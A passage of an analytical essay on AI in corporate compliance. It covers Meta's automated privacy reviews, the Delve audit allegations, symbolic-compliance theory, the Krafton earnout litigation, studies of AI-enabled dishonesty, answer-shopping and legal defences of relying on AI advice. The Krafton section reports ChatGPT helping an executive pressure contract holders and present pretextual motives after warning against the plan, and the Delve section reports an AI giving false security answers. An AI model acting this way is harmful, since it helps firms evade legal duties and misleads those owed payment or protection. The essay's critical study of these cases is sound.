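2. In most cases, the team then receives an "instant decision" from an AI-driven system, which identifies risk areas and sets requirements to address them. The system could miss the danger to the woman, or treat a new use of old data as routine.
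3. The team decides whether it wants a human review. Projects that involve new risks may still get one, but it is no longer the default. A team that has not noticed a risk has no reason to ask.
4. Before launch, the team verifies that it has met the requirements. If the system asked only for a way to turn the suggestions off, the team can truthfully confirm that it has built one.
5. Meta audits the automated decisions on projects that no human assessed. If the auditors see only the questionnaire and the decision, they will have the same incomplete account that the system had.

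The review starts with the team's favourable description, and each later step may depend on it. Human assessors also relied on what the team told them, but they could ask questions and withhold approval until they got answers.

Product teams also have a reason not to look for privacy problems. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that the company evaluates them on how quickly they launch products and not primarily on privacy. An anonymous former executive expected more launches with less scrutiny and opposition, and therefore higher risks.

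### Meta's reply

Meta answered that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". This is consistent with the 90% figure if most product changes are minor, as they may well be. Minor changes, such as a new button colour, rarely need a privacy lawyer's review.

But a person or system has to classify a project as low-risk before the experts can safely ignore it. If the questionnaire leaves out the former partner, the contact feature will look low-risk. The documents also show that Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Allyn and Bond do not report that Meta had decided to automate them.

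Audits could reveal such mistakes, depending on how many decisions Meta checks and how well. If it automated 18,000 decisions a year and 1% of them missed a serious risk, there would be 180 errors. A random audit of 200 decisions would include two of these on average. If the auditors recognized 40% of the errors they saw, they would have about a 45% chance of finding none. A clean audit would then be weak evidence that the system was safe. Meta could do better by checking more decisions about children's data or location, where a mistake would do the most harm.

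The EU may be partly protected. According to an internal announcement, Meta's European headquarters in Ireland will continue to make decisions about and oversee products and user data in the EU, but this does not guarantee that a person there will review each change.

Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, go further than the former employees. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, they argue that AI can only replicate patterns from its training, so a system trained on Meta's past approvals would approve the same kinds of harmful product again and could not identify a new risk.

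The first part of this argument is persuasive if Meta trained its system on past approvals, but Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji do not show that it did. A system could instead apply written rules, which would repeat past mistakes only if the rules contained them. The second part seems too strong, since a general language model can describe risks that no Meta reviewer recorded. A current model would probably give a useful answer if asked how a stalker might misuse the contact feature, but that helps only if Meta's process includes such questions.

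### Staff cuts and a different description

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organization. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the reported total at more than 100, while Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, gives no number. Both draw on an article by Business Insider, which had obtained a memo in which Protti attributed the cuts to a move from "bespoke, manual reviews to a more consistent and automated process". GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* lists product risk programme managers among the roles affected.

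Those managers may have spent most of their time on forms that software can now fill in. But Meta's reply to its critics depended on having experts available for novel and complex issues. The cuts also make the change harder to reverse if the automated reviews turn out to be poor.

By March 2026, Meta was describing more human involvement than the 2025 slide had suggested. Protti writes that in most cases AI does a "first pass" while experts double-check its accuracy and oversee it. This could mean that experts review every decision before launch, which would restore the old safeguard, or that they review only a sample afterwards, which would not. The second reading seems more likely, because the same article calls for a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default".

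The system can now also fill in documents in advance, scan product proposals and look for problems while engineers write the code. If it examined the contact feature's design and code, it would rely less on the team's own description. But when it fills in a form in advance, a busy engineer may confirm an answer without reading it.

Protti says the results are clear and outcomes are dramatically better, but gives no error rates, audit results or number of projects that the reviews stopped. The article therefore describes what Meta intends the system to do and provides almost no evidence of how well it works.

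### The accusations against Delve

Delve's products were meant to prove, often to a company's own customers, that the company follows the rules. The main one concerned SOC 2, a voluntary American standard under which an independent accounting firm examines a company's security measures. For a "Type II" report, the firm assesses whether those measures worked over a period of months. Delve also sold help with the GDPR and HIPAA, the American law on health data.

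Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after dropping out of MIT, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of Delve's clients, accused the company of faking compliance. The accusation, published in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), was based on that client's experience and on hundreds of leaked reports. The company replied in *Response to Misleading Claims*, and its founders added a statement in early April, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* (Kaushik).

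| Subject | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance, and audit firms signed them | Independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports |
| Similar wording | 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports contain the same passage | Common standards make overlap normal, and auditors supply the templates |
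| Evidence | The platform offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened | The minutes are templates, which customers must review and edit |
| The leak | Delve left a spreadsheet of client reports open to the public | An attacker bought the product under false pretences and stole data |

The two accounts of the leak are partly compatible. In an email to clients that DeepDelver reproduces, Kaushik blamed human error for making the spreadsheet public and acknowledged that it linked to draft audit reports. Someone could have copied the exposed file and also taken other data. Either way, the source's motives do not determine whether the reports were genuine.

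Delve's explanation accounts for only some of the shared wording. Two companies that follow the same standard will describe many of the same measures, but an auditor's findings about them should differ. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II reports stated that no customer had left the company during the audit period. If each company had even a 2% chance of losing a customer in that time, independently of the others, the chance that none did would be about 0.5%. All 259 reports also contained the same sentence with a word missing.

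Delve's strongest defence is that the leaked files were drafts. Using a standard draft would be sloppy but not fraudulent if auditors later tested each company and rewrote the findings. DeepDelver anticipated this defence, compared some drafts with the final versions, and reported that the only difference was the auditor's digital signature. The auditors' test records would be much better evidence, because they would show whether anyone had examined the companies before signing.

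*Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the information security advisory firm IANS, repeats the counts but treats the claims as allegations. In the April statement, the founders apologized to customers for the inconvenience and admitted that the company had fallen short of its own standard as it grew quickly. Delve offered customers free new audits, dropped some audit firms and stopped "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". These steps suggest that something was wrong with the audits, but a company might also take them to reassure worried customers.

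Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. The Tech reports that Kocalar called this "parting ways", but Hills writes in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* that Y Combinator's head confirmed asking Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several clients announced they were moving to competitors. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a class action.

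### How much AI Delve used

Delve advertised AI agents that would collect evidence and write reports, but AI seems to have had little to do with the alleged fakery. DeepDelver describes the product as "practically devoid of any real AI" and the reports as templates that a script filled in from a spreadsheet. Some drafts contained strings such as "sdf", which someone had apparently typed into the spreadsheet as a test.

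Kaushik disputes this account, citing more than 600 automated tests and DeepDelver's statement that Delve's AI answered about 70% of a security questionnaire from a potential customer. But DeepDelver was complaining that many of those answers were false. The AI had relied on written policies that the client had adopted from Delve's templates but not followed, so it answered that the client had carried out a lengthy security test that never happened.

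Delve's other AI feature, a chatbot, apparently gave better advice. More than half the time, it told DeepDelver that the evidence on the platform was insufficient, but the client went ahead anyway. DeepDelver admits that the client knew the policies were inaccurate when it adopted them and kept quiet about the false answers because it wanted the sale.

The Delve case is therefore weak evidence about how often AI gives wrong compliance advice, but better evidence that a correct warning may achieve little when a firm mainly wants the certificate.

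### How symbols come to count as compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed a theory that helps explain both cases. In *Working Law* (2016), she studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination but did not specify how employers should comply. Employers wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal-opportunity offices and set up complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to other employers until they became normal.

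Judges then began to treat the policies and procedures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this *legal endogeneity*, because the organizations the law was supposed to regulate had helped define what it required. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined about a thousand federal employment opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such policies and procedures.

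Symbolic compliance can occur without anyone lying, because a personnel manager may sincerely believe in a complaint procedure that never helps anybody. But the same procedure can protect workers if someone independent investigates their complaints.

Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied the theory to data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Privacy laws also contain vague duties, and firms respond with policies, impact assessments, training and audits. Waldman argues that regulators and courts risk mistaking this paper trail for actual protection. Firms also buy compliance software, and the vendor's engineers can build their own reading of the law into it.

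On this theory, Delve's customers bought a symbol because other companies accepted it. DeepDelver found that quite a few large firms ticked an internal box without ever looking at the SOC 2 report or the client's web page of security claims. Delve had filled in that page before the client did any work, and DeepDelver reports that the page helped the client close deals. When stricter customers asked to see the security test itself, the client had nothing to show them and lost sales.

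At Meta, the symbol would be a completed questionnaire with every requirement marked as met. The contact feature could have such a questionnaire and still expose the woman's neighbourhood. The share of projects that the reviews change, delay or stop is one measure of whether they have substance. If that share fell sharply after automation while the products stayed much the same, the reviews would probably have become more symbolic.

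Automation makes symbols of compliance cheaper to produce, and a firm that only wants the paperwork will take advantage of that. It can also make real compliance cheaper, for example if Meta's system finds a privacy flaw in the code and an engineer fixes it. Edelman's theory does not predict which effect will be larger. Authorities also do not always accept the symbol. Hungary's regulator read Budapest Bank's documents, found no real safeguards in them and fined the bank.

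### Whether human review was any better

Comparing automated review with an ideal human review can make automation look worse than it is, and Meta's record under human review was flawed. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy programme for the FTC and found its controls effective over the two years to February 2017. Facebook had learned during that period that a developer had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In 2023 the FTC alleged that an independent assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the programme that followed the second settlement. Meta contested the agency's action.

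Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji give another example that helps Meta's case, perhaps unintentionally. An internal policy had allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it. The policy set rules for chatbots and was not an ordinary product review, but it shows that several layers of human approval can fail badly.

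Auditing had similar problems before Delve. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, writes that the industry had already turned SOC 2 into "a checkbox exercise". Munera, in *Too Sassy for Compliance 2*, says none of the alleged structural problems are new to professional compliance assessors.

Automation should therefore be compared with what reviewers actually did, including when they had many forms left to read and little time. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that a company needs more AI if it wants both speed and quality, because people can only do so much in a given time, but that the systems still need human checks.

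Krieger's criticism still partly holds despite this objection. Krieger warned that some past self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". The new process relies more on the product team's own assessment, so it could give a larger role to one of the weaker parts of the old system.

Meta could test this directly with several hundred past projects, including some whose problems came to light only after launch. It could give the original project descriptions to the automated system and to reviewers who did not know the outcomes, then count the serious risks each missed and the harmless projects each delayed. Protti's article reports no such comparison.

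Human and automated review would fail differently even if their error rates were equal. If one reviewer overlooks the danger of location-based suggestions, a colleague may notice it in the next project, whereas an automated system could make the same mistake in every product that uses location. Once Meta discovers the mistake, though, it can correct the system for every product at once, which is much harder with hundreds of reviewers. Discovering it may depend on someone inside the company who is willing to object, and Meta now employs fewer people whose job is to do that.

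## Krafton: an executive who turned to ChatGPT after his lawyers' warning

In 2025 ChatGPT told the chief executive of Krafton, a South Korean video game company, that a payment he wanted to avoid would be hard to cancel, then helped him plan how to avoid it. Like the client that went ahead after Delve's chatbot told it that its evidence was insufficient, he proceeded despite the warning, but with far more money at stake. The dispute concerned a contract for the sale of a company, not surveillance or data-protection law, but it is unusually well documented because a Delaware court examined his messages.

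### The earnout

In October 2021 Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater survival game *Subnautica*, for $500 million. It also agreed to an *earnout*, an extra payment that depends on how a business performs after its sale. According to Vice Chancellor Will's opinion in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), Krafton would owe $3.12 for each dollar of the studio's revenue above $69.8 million, up to a limit of $250 million, which the studio would reach at about $150 million in revenue.

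Krafton therefore stood to gain if the studio's next game came out late. To protect themselves against this, the sellers had ensured that the studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its manager, Ted Gill, would keep control of its operations, including launch timing, for as long as any one of them worked there. Krafton could fire them only for serious misconduct, such as fraud or intentional dishonesty.

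By May 2025 the studio was planning to release an early version of *Subnautica 2* in August. Krafton's finance team projected an earnout of $191.8 million, about twice Krafton's $93.5 million valuation of the studio at the time. Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, had led the purchase and feared that paying the earnout would make him look like a "pushover".

### The warning and the chatbot

On 2 June Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned Kim that firing the three with cause would probably not remove the earnout and could lead to a lawsuit and damage the company's reputation. In *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger attribute this warning to Krafton's legal team. Will attributes it to Park, although Kim had already brought in the legal department by then.

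Kim turned to ChatGPT, then complained to Park that it "starts to answer that it is difficult to cancel the earn-out". Kim later deleted this chat, and admitted at trial to deleting specific, relevant ChatGPT logs. Nobody can now check whether this was ChatGPT's first answer, but the word "starts" may mean that earlier replies were more encouraging.

The answer was sound and matched Park's warning. But ChatGPT also suggested an internal task force, which Kim set up as "Project X" to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. Kim then asked what to do if the negotiations failed, and ChatGPT wrote a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario". Will found that over the next month Krafton followed most of its recommendations.

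| ChatGPT's recommendation | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Repeat that quality and fans' trust come first, and counter the image of a large corporation against a small studio | Posted a message to fans on the studio's websites, falsely claiming that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game again |
| Lock down publishing rights on Steam, an online game store, and access to the code | Took control of the studio's Steam publishing, so that it could not release the game |
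| Prepare memos on the contract, log communications and seek outside advice | Sent the founders a letter with three demands and gathered material on Cleveland's film projects |

Some of the strategy was ordinary business advice, such as offering key staff incentives to stay. Taking over publishing on Steam was different because the contract gave the studio's leaders control over launches.

Negotiations stalled in late June. Krafton's head of strategy told Kim that it might be easier to "just do a takeover", and Kim replied, "Set a date." On 1 July Krafton fired all three leaders. The only reason Krafton gave in the termination letters was that the leaders intended to release the game prematurely. Krafton's own creative director had supported releasing the early version that year.

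### The ruling and the settlement

The former shareholders sued through their representative, Fortis Advisors. Krafton then dropped its original reason for the dismissals and argued instead that the founders had secretly gone into semi-retirement and that all three leaders had downloaded large amounts of company data.

Will rejected both arguments in the ruling of 16 March 2026. Cleveland and McGuire had cut back their work, but Krafton had known and accepted this. The downloads were wrong, but the three had downloaded the files to protect the studio's work during the takeover, and had returned them. Neither the reduced work nor the downloads amounted to intentional dishonesty, and Will called Krafton's new justifications pretextual.

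The court reinstated Gill, ordered Krafton to restore access to Steam, and extended the earnout period by 258 days to make up for the time Gill was out of the job. It did not reinstate the founders, whose roles had already become peripheral. The court would decide in a second phase how much money Krafton owed.

The case seems to have ended without a second-phase ruling or an appeal. Parreno (2026), in *Subnautica 2 Devs Are Getting Higher Bonuses Than They Were Contractually Obligated*, reports that the two sides kept fighting over the game's early release. On 1 July 2026, Krafton announced a settlement without giving the terms, according to 문 (2026), in *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의*, an article on the Korean news site iNews24. Wilson, in *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit*, reports that Gill stepped down again as part of the settlement and that the developers will receive much larger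 bonuses.

According to a Taiwanese report, 楊 (2026), *不想發2.5億獎金 遊戲執行長聽ChatGPT裁員...奪權大戰落幕*, the bonuses totaled $250 million and the game sold more than four million copies. If the bonus figure is right, Krafton agreed after a year of litigation to pay as much as the maximum earnout.

### Continued help towards a fixed goal

After ChatGPT advised that cancelling the earnout would be difficult, Kim, who still wanted to avoid the full payment, asked for a plan to put pressure on the people entitled to it. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* says that ChatGPT gave the warning but "nevertheless provided a strategy". An accuracy test that scored only the warning would have missed the strategy, which was the more harmful part of the advice.

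The strategy's summary, as Will quotes it, does not mention that locking the studio out of Steam might itself breach the contract, though the full document may. A better adviser would have applied the earlier warning to each step, starting with the clause that gave the studio control over launches.

Something similar could happen at the home-repair company. Suppose the chatbot correctly tells the manager that logging the vans in the evening is probably unlawful. The manager then asks for a reply to a technician who has complained, and later for a plan in case others refuse to sign the consent form. Both requests look like routine drafting, and a model that treats each as a new task may do them well. The sycophancy tests described earlier did not measure whether a model holds to a correct warning after the user decides to ignore it.

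The strategy ChatGPT gave Krafton also shows how a model can help a company disguise its motives. ChatGPT advised Krafton to present its actions as a defence of quality, and the termination letters gave a similar reason. According to Zuckerman Spaeder's *How a Chatbot Broke Up a Corporate Marriage*, the exchanges show that Krafton first planned to freeze out the founders and came up with business reasons afterwards. An engineer or regulator who saw only those reasons might have taken them for the motive.

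ChatGPT's effect on the outcome is less clear. Kim was considering dismissals before consulting it, and one Krafton employee already suspected in May that colleagues were "trying to create excuses" not to pay. Krafton's head of strategy proposed the takeover in late June, and its legal department wrote the letter to the founders. An executive trying to avoid a nine-figure payment might well have found the same plan without a chatbot. The case is strong evidence that a model can help a firm work around a correct warning, but it gives little reason to think that Krafton would have heeded the warning without ChatGPT.

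One case also doesn't show how often this happens. The public knows about Kim's chats because the sellers could afford to sue, and the chats, which were not legally privileged, became evidence. The sellers also had a contract that set out their rights. The technicians have rights under the GDPR, but few could pay for a trial like this one.

### Experiments on delegation and advice

Experiments that Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025 offer some evidence on whether AI makes people behave less honestly. Participants could have a machine behave dishonestly on their behalf. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) summarizes two findings. Participants asked for more dishonesty when they could give the machine a general goal, or examples to learn from, than when they had to spell out each action. Machines were also much more willing than human delegates to carry out fully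 unethical instructions.

A general goal lets people benefit from cheating without telling anyone to cheat. Most users give chatbots goals of this kind. The repair company's manager could ask for "a tracking policy that staff will accept" without asking the model to hide the evening logs. The finding about human delegates also matters, because an employee who refuses a dishonest instruction can stop a plan, or at least make the manager state it openly.

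However, these experiments concern delegation, and Kim mostly asked for advice that Krafton's staff then carried out. An older experiment, reported in *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), is closer to that situation. People reported the result of a die roll and could gain by lying. Honest reports would average 3.5, but the average was higher in all nine groups of more than 160 people each, so some people lied whatever advice they got. Dishonest advice written by GPT-2, an early language model, increased the lying considerably, even when people knew an AI had written it. Advice to be honest had no detectable effect.

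The second result fits Krafton fairly well because Kim received two discouraging answers and acted on neither. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) concludes that people use AI advice to justify lying for profit, and that telling them where the advice comes from is not enough to prevent this. The effect may not be specific to AI, because earlier research cited in the 2021 paper found that people also shift responsibility onto human advisers.

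None of this measures how firms behave. Firms might be more honest than the participants, who reported die rolls alone, because a manager has colleagues who may object and a company can lose a lawsuit. But responsibility is also easier to spread around in a firm. At Krafton, one person consulted the chatbot, another circulated the plan, and others wrote the letter. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could give compliance teams the same doubtful plan, with and without a chatbot, and count how many approve it.

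### Answer-shopping

Kim moved on to a different question after an unwelcome answer. A manager who instead keeps rewording the same question until a model answers "permitted" is *answer-shopping*.

If each wording of an unlawful plan has a 10% chance of getting the wrong answer "permitted", and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 65% chance of getting that answer at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

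In practice, a model's answers to different wordings of a question are correlated, because the same error about a rule often affects all of them, as it did when New York's chatbot was asked about housing vouchers. Correlation can also protect a firm, since a model that interprets the rule correctly will probably keep giving the right answer.

The table shows how much this matters. In every column, the model is wrong 10% of the time on average across many unlawful plans. In the middle column, it is never wrong about half of the plans and is wrong 20% of the time about the rest. In the last column, it always repeats its first answer.

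| Attempts | Independent answers | Errors on half of the plans | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 10% |

So 65% is too high if some plans are harder to get approved than others and the error rate for each plan stays fixed. But the rate may rise, because a manager learns from each refusal what to leave out. If the chance of a wrong "permitted" were 10% on the first attempt, then 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% on the next four, there would be a 68% chance of getting at least one in five attempts.

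By the last attempt, the model may be applying the law correctly. If the manager has removed the evening logs and the dismissals from the description, "permitted" could be the right answer to the question as asked, but it would still be wrong for the app that the company runs.

Shopping for an answer also makes "permitted" much less informative. Suppose a firm has 100 plans, half of them lawful, and a model that answers correctly 90% of the time on both kinds. If the firm asks once about each plan, the model clears 45 lawful plans and 5 unlawful ones, so 90% of its clearances are correct. If the firm asks up to ten times about each plan, stopping at the first "permitted", and the answers are independent, the model clears practically all 50 lawful plans and about 33 unlawful ones. Only about 61% of the clearances are then correct, even though the model still gets 90% of individual answers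 right.

Firms can shop among lawyers too, but at the rates Renda and colleagues found, ten two-hour opinions would cost between EUR 5,000 and 32,000. A lawyer also remembers what the client said last week and may notice that the client has stopped mentioning the evening logs. Even a new lawyer can ask what the previous one advised, while a new chat may not include the earlier answers.

Lawyers also generally have a professional duty not to knowingly help a client commit a crime or fraud. But breaking a contract is usually neither, and Krafton's legal department took part in the campaign against the studio. Some lawyers are also more accommodating than others, and a firm that hires those lawyers gets much the same result as a manager who keeps rewording a prompt.

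A manager who realizes that the first question left out a fact should ask again, and a second model may catch the first one's error. Asking again is a problem if the firm would have stopped at a first answer of "permitted". To guard against this, the firm could decide in advance how many times to ask, have someone outside the project write the question, and keep every answer. Nine refusals followed by one approval would normally be a reason to stop and call a lawyer, but if the project file contains only the tenth answer, no one reading it can tell that the firm asked more than once.

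## Whether a firm can defend itself by saying the AI approved

If a regulator investigates the home-repair company's tracking app, the manager will probably point to the paragraph filed under "legal", but that is unlikely to work as a defence. In most legal systems, a mistake about the law does not excuse breaking it. Otherwise a firm could gain by staying ignorant or by choosing an ill-informed adviser.

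The rule has exceptions, but courts and legislatures designed them around human advisers. No court seems to have decided whether a chatbot's answer can satisfy any of them.

### Offences that require knowledge

Some American offences require proof that the defendant knew the conduct was illegal. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), an airline pilot who had stopped filing tax returns said he believed that wages were not income. The Supreme Court held that a sincere belief of this kind would defeat a charge of wilful tax evasion even if it was unreasonable. The more unreasonable the belief, though, the more likely a jury is to conclude that the defendant never held it.

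A chat log could help in such a case, because the defendant's belief matters, whatever its source. Most surveillance and data-protection rules do not require this kind of knowledge, but some set lower penalties for negligence. Under Illinois's biometric privacy law, damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Suppose the call centre collected voiceprints from 200 agents in Illinois without written releases. If an AI answer persuaded the court that the firm had been negligent rather than reckless, the firm would still have broken the law, but its exposure would fall from $1 million to $200,000.

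### Advice from a lawyer

In American federal courts, a defendant can cite a lawyer's advice as evidence that they did not intend to break the law. Courts word the requirements differently, but the defendant generally must have told the lawyer all the relevant facts, asked in good faith whether a plan was lawful, been told that it was, and followed that advice. The defence does not help against a charge that requires no unlawful intent.

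This defence in its usual form probably fails because a chatbot is not a lawyer. The repair company would have failed even if a lawyer had given the same reply, because the manager's question mentioned neither the evening logs nor the dismissals, so the advice would not have covered the app the company built.

A firm's defence is more likely to succeed if a lawyer checks the AI's answer and adopts it. The advice is then the lawyer's, and the firm can rely on it if the lawyer knew the facts. But a firm that uses this defence normally gives up the confidentiality of its other communications with lawyers on the same subject, including any unfavourable opinions.

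### Tax advisers and tax software

American tax law has the most developed rules on relying on an adviser. In *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court set out three conditions for avoiding a penalty on underpaid tax in this way:

1. The adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify the reliance.
2. The taxpayer gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information.
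3. The taxpayer actually relied in good faith on the adviser's judgment.

The first condition is the main obstacle for a chatbot. Treasury regulations also define advice as the analysis or conclusion of a "person" other than the taxpayer. A court could take a broader view, since a current model may answer tax-law questions better than many people who prepare returns, but the court would have to stretch the wording.

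Taxpayers who blamed ordinary tax software for their errors have mostly lost in Tax Court. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the court said that such software is only as good as the information people put into it. In *Lam v. Commissioner* (2010), a couple who had used TurboTax pointed out that Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner had also made tax mistakes while using it, but they still had to pay the penalty. The taxpayer won in *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), but the court excused an isolated data-entry mistake, not relying on the program to get the law right.

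A chatbot resembles a human adviser more than TurboTax does, because it can interpret a rule and recommend a course of action. A court might therefore treat reliance on it more generously. But the reasoning in *Bunney*, which matches the second *Neonatology* condition, applies equally to a manager who gives the chatbot an incomplete account.

### Official statements and government chatbots

American courts are more forgiving when the mistaken advice comes from the government. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission led witnesses to believe they could refuse to answer its questions, and the state then prosecuted them for refusing. The Supreme Court overturned convictions obtained in this way as fundamentally unfair. Later courts have generally allowed this defense only if an official who had authority over the subject and knew the relevant facts told the defendant that the conduct was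 legal, and the defendant reasonably relied on that advice.

The question is harder when a government runs the chatbot. New York's penal law excuses a mistake based on an official interpretation by a body legally responsible for administering, enforcing or interpreting the law in question. The city chatbot's false advice that owners could take workers' tips could hardly qualify, because state law governs tips. An owner who relied on its false answer about refusing cash would have a stronger argument, because that rule is city law. But the city's technology office, which ran the bot, does not enforce that law. The exception also covers only criminal liability, and the penalties for refusing cash are civil.

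An owner could fairly reply that the city had offered the bot as a trusted source on compliance, and that a restaurant should not have to work out which office was behind it. This argument is strongest for an owner who relied on the bot before the city posted its prominent warning in 2024, and it seems a good reason to reduce a penalty. The waiters could still claim their tips from the owner, however, because the city's mistake does not cancel what the owner owes them.

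*Dutch regulators draft chatbot guidance* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the Dutch data-protection and consumer authorities published a draft on 30 November with five principles for chatbots that businesses and government bodies use with the public. These include giving correct information and testing the chatbot regularly. Such a standard could make it easier to criticize the body that runs a faulty bot, but it would not by itself excuse a business that followed a wrong answer.

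### Schenker: a law firm's advice was not enough

The EU's Court of Justice took a strict view of professional advice in *Schenker*, a competition case. According to its *Judgment in Case C-681/11* (2013), Schenker and 30 other freight companies belonged to an Austrian group that agreed on prices. An Austrian court had declared the group a "minor cartel" under national law in 1996, and a law firm specializing in competition law had also concluded that the group was not prohibited. After the European Commission made surprise visits to freight companies in 2007, a Viennese court held that the companies were not at fault, partly because they had sought legal advice in advance.

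The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that a firm that breaks EU competition law cannot escape a fine because a lawyer or a national authority led it to misjudge the law. The firm can rely on a "legitimate expectation" only if the competent authority gave it precise assurances, which a private lawyer cannot do. The Austrian decision did not help either, partly because it applied only national competition law. An AI model's answer has a similar flaw if it is based on the wrong country's law.

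Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court on the case, had proposed a more lenient approach. *Not worth the paper it is written on* (Sanchez-Graells, 2013) quotes the question she considered, whether a firm should be excused if it followed an experienced competition lawyer's advice and could not have been expected to spot the mistake. Kokott would have allowed the excuse under strict conditions, including that the lawyer be independent and receive a full and accurate account of the facts. An AI answer would fail the first condition, and the repair company's question would fail the second.

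The European Law Blog's *The principle of fault in EU competition law* (2013) also criticized the judgment, because it seemed to end any chance that national competition authorities would give firms individual guidance they could rely on. Punishing a firm that took every reasonable precaution seems harsh and gives other firms less reason to ask for advice. But if a favourable opinion protected firms from fines, they would have even more reason to go answer-shopping.

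EU courts generally expect "precise assurances" to be unconditional and consistent, and to come from an authorized source. A lawyer cannot give such assurances, but a regulator's own chatbot might seem to. Its answers would be hard to treat as unconditional if they came with a disclaimer, and they would be inconsistent if it answered the same question differently, as New York's chatbot did.

### Deutsche Wohnen: fault and GDPR fines

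*Schenker* concerned competition law. The leading judgment on fault under the GDPR is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023). Deutsche Wohnen, a German property company that indirectly held about 163,000 homes, stored tenants' identity documents and their tax, social security and health insurance data in an electronic archive. During an inspection in 2017, Berlin's data-protection authority could not establish whether the storage was necessary or whether the company would delete data it no longer needed. In 2019 the authority fined the company nearly EUR 14.4 million.

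The Court held that an authority may fine a firm under the GDPR only if the firm infringed it intentionally or negligently. It rejected the argument by Germany, Estonia, Norway and the Council of the EU that member states could allow fines without proof of fault.

This helps firms less than it may seem to. An authority can fine a firm that "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", whether or not the firm knew it was breaking the GDPR. The authority does not have to identify the employee responsible or show that senior management knew. The owner of the repair company could not escape a fine by explaining that a manager had trusted a chatbot.

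The Court took this test of fault from *Schenker* but did not mention that judgment's ruling on legal advice. It therefore remains open whether a firm that relied on wrong advice could ever show that it was not negligent under the GDPR. On the strict view, if a specialist law firm's advice could not protect a firm, a chatbot's cannot either. On the more lenient view, some GDPR questions are so unsettled that a careful firm could get them wrong without being negligent, and its record of seeking advice would be part of the evidence that it took care.

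The lenient view is plausible for a question such as whether a stress score counts as health data. It offers little defence for the tracking app, because the GDPR itself requires consent to be freely given, and a firm that dismisses people based on their data almost certainly knows that this use matters to them.

An AI's answer may reduce a fine even if it does not prevent one. Under Article 83 of the GDPR, authorities must consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent, as well as any other mitigating factor. The maximum fine for breaching the basic principles, including the conditions for consent, is EUR 20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because fines must be proportionate, a firm with forty employees would normally pay far less, and the authority's view of its conduct could greatly affect the amount.

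The requirement of fault applies to fines. An authority can also order a firm to change or stop what it is doing, and an order to switch off the evening logs may help the technicians more than a fine would. The technicians could also claim compensation. In *juris* (2024), the Court of Justice held that a firm cannot avoid such a claim merely by blaming a person acting under its authority. The same presumably applies to a firm that blames its software.

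### The duty to show compliance

The GDPR also requires a firm to be able to show that it complies. Under this *accountability* duty in Article 5(2), the repair company would have to show its legal basis for the tracking, why it needed a location every minute, and how long it kept the data. Recital 74 adds that a firm should be able to show that its protective measures are effective.

The manager's file shows only that someone asked a question and got an answer. It contains no evidence that technicians could refuse to sign, or that the company had considered logging only at the start and end of a job. A longer AI answer would not supply this evidence unless the company had investigated those points and given the model the results. AI could still help, for example by listing the facts the company needs to establish. If an impact assessment shows a high risk that the firm cannot reduce, Article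 36 requires it to consult the data-protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority's written advice would carry much more weight than a chatbot's.

### Whether chats are confidential

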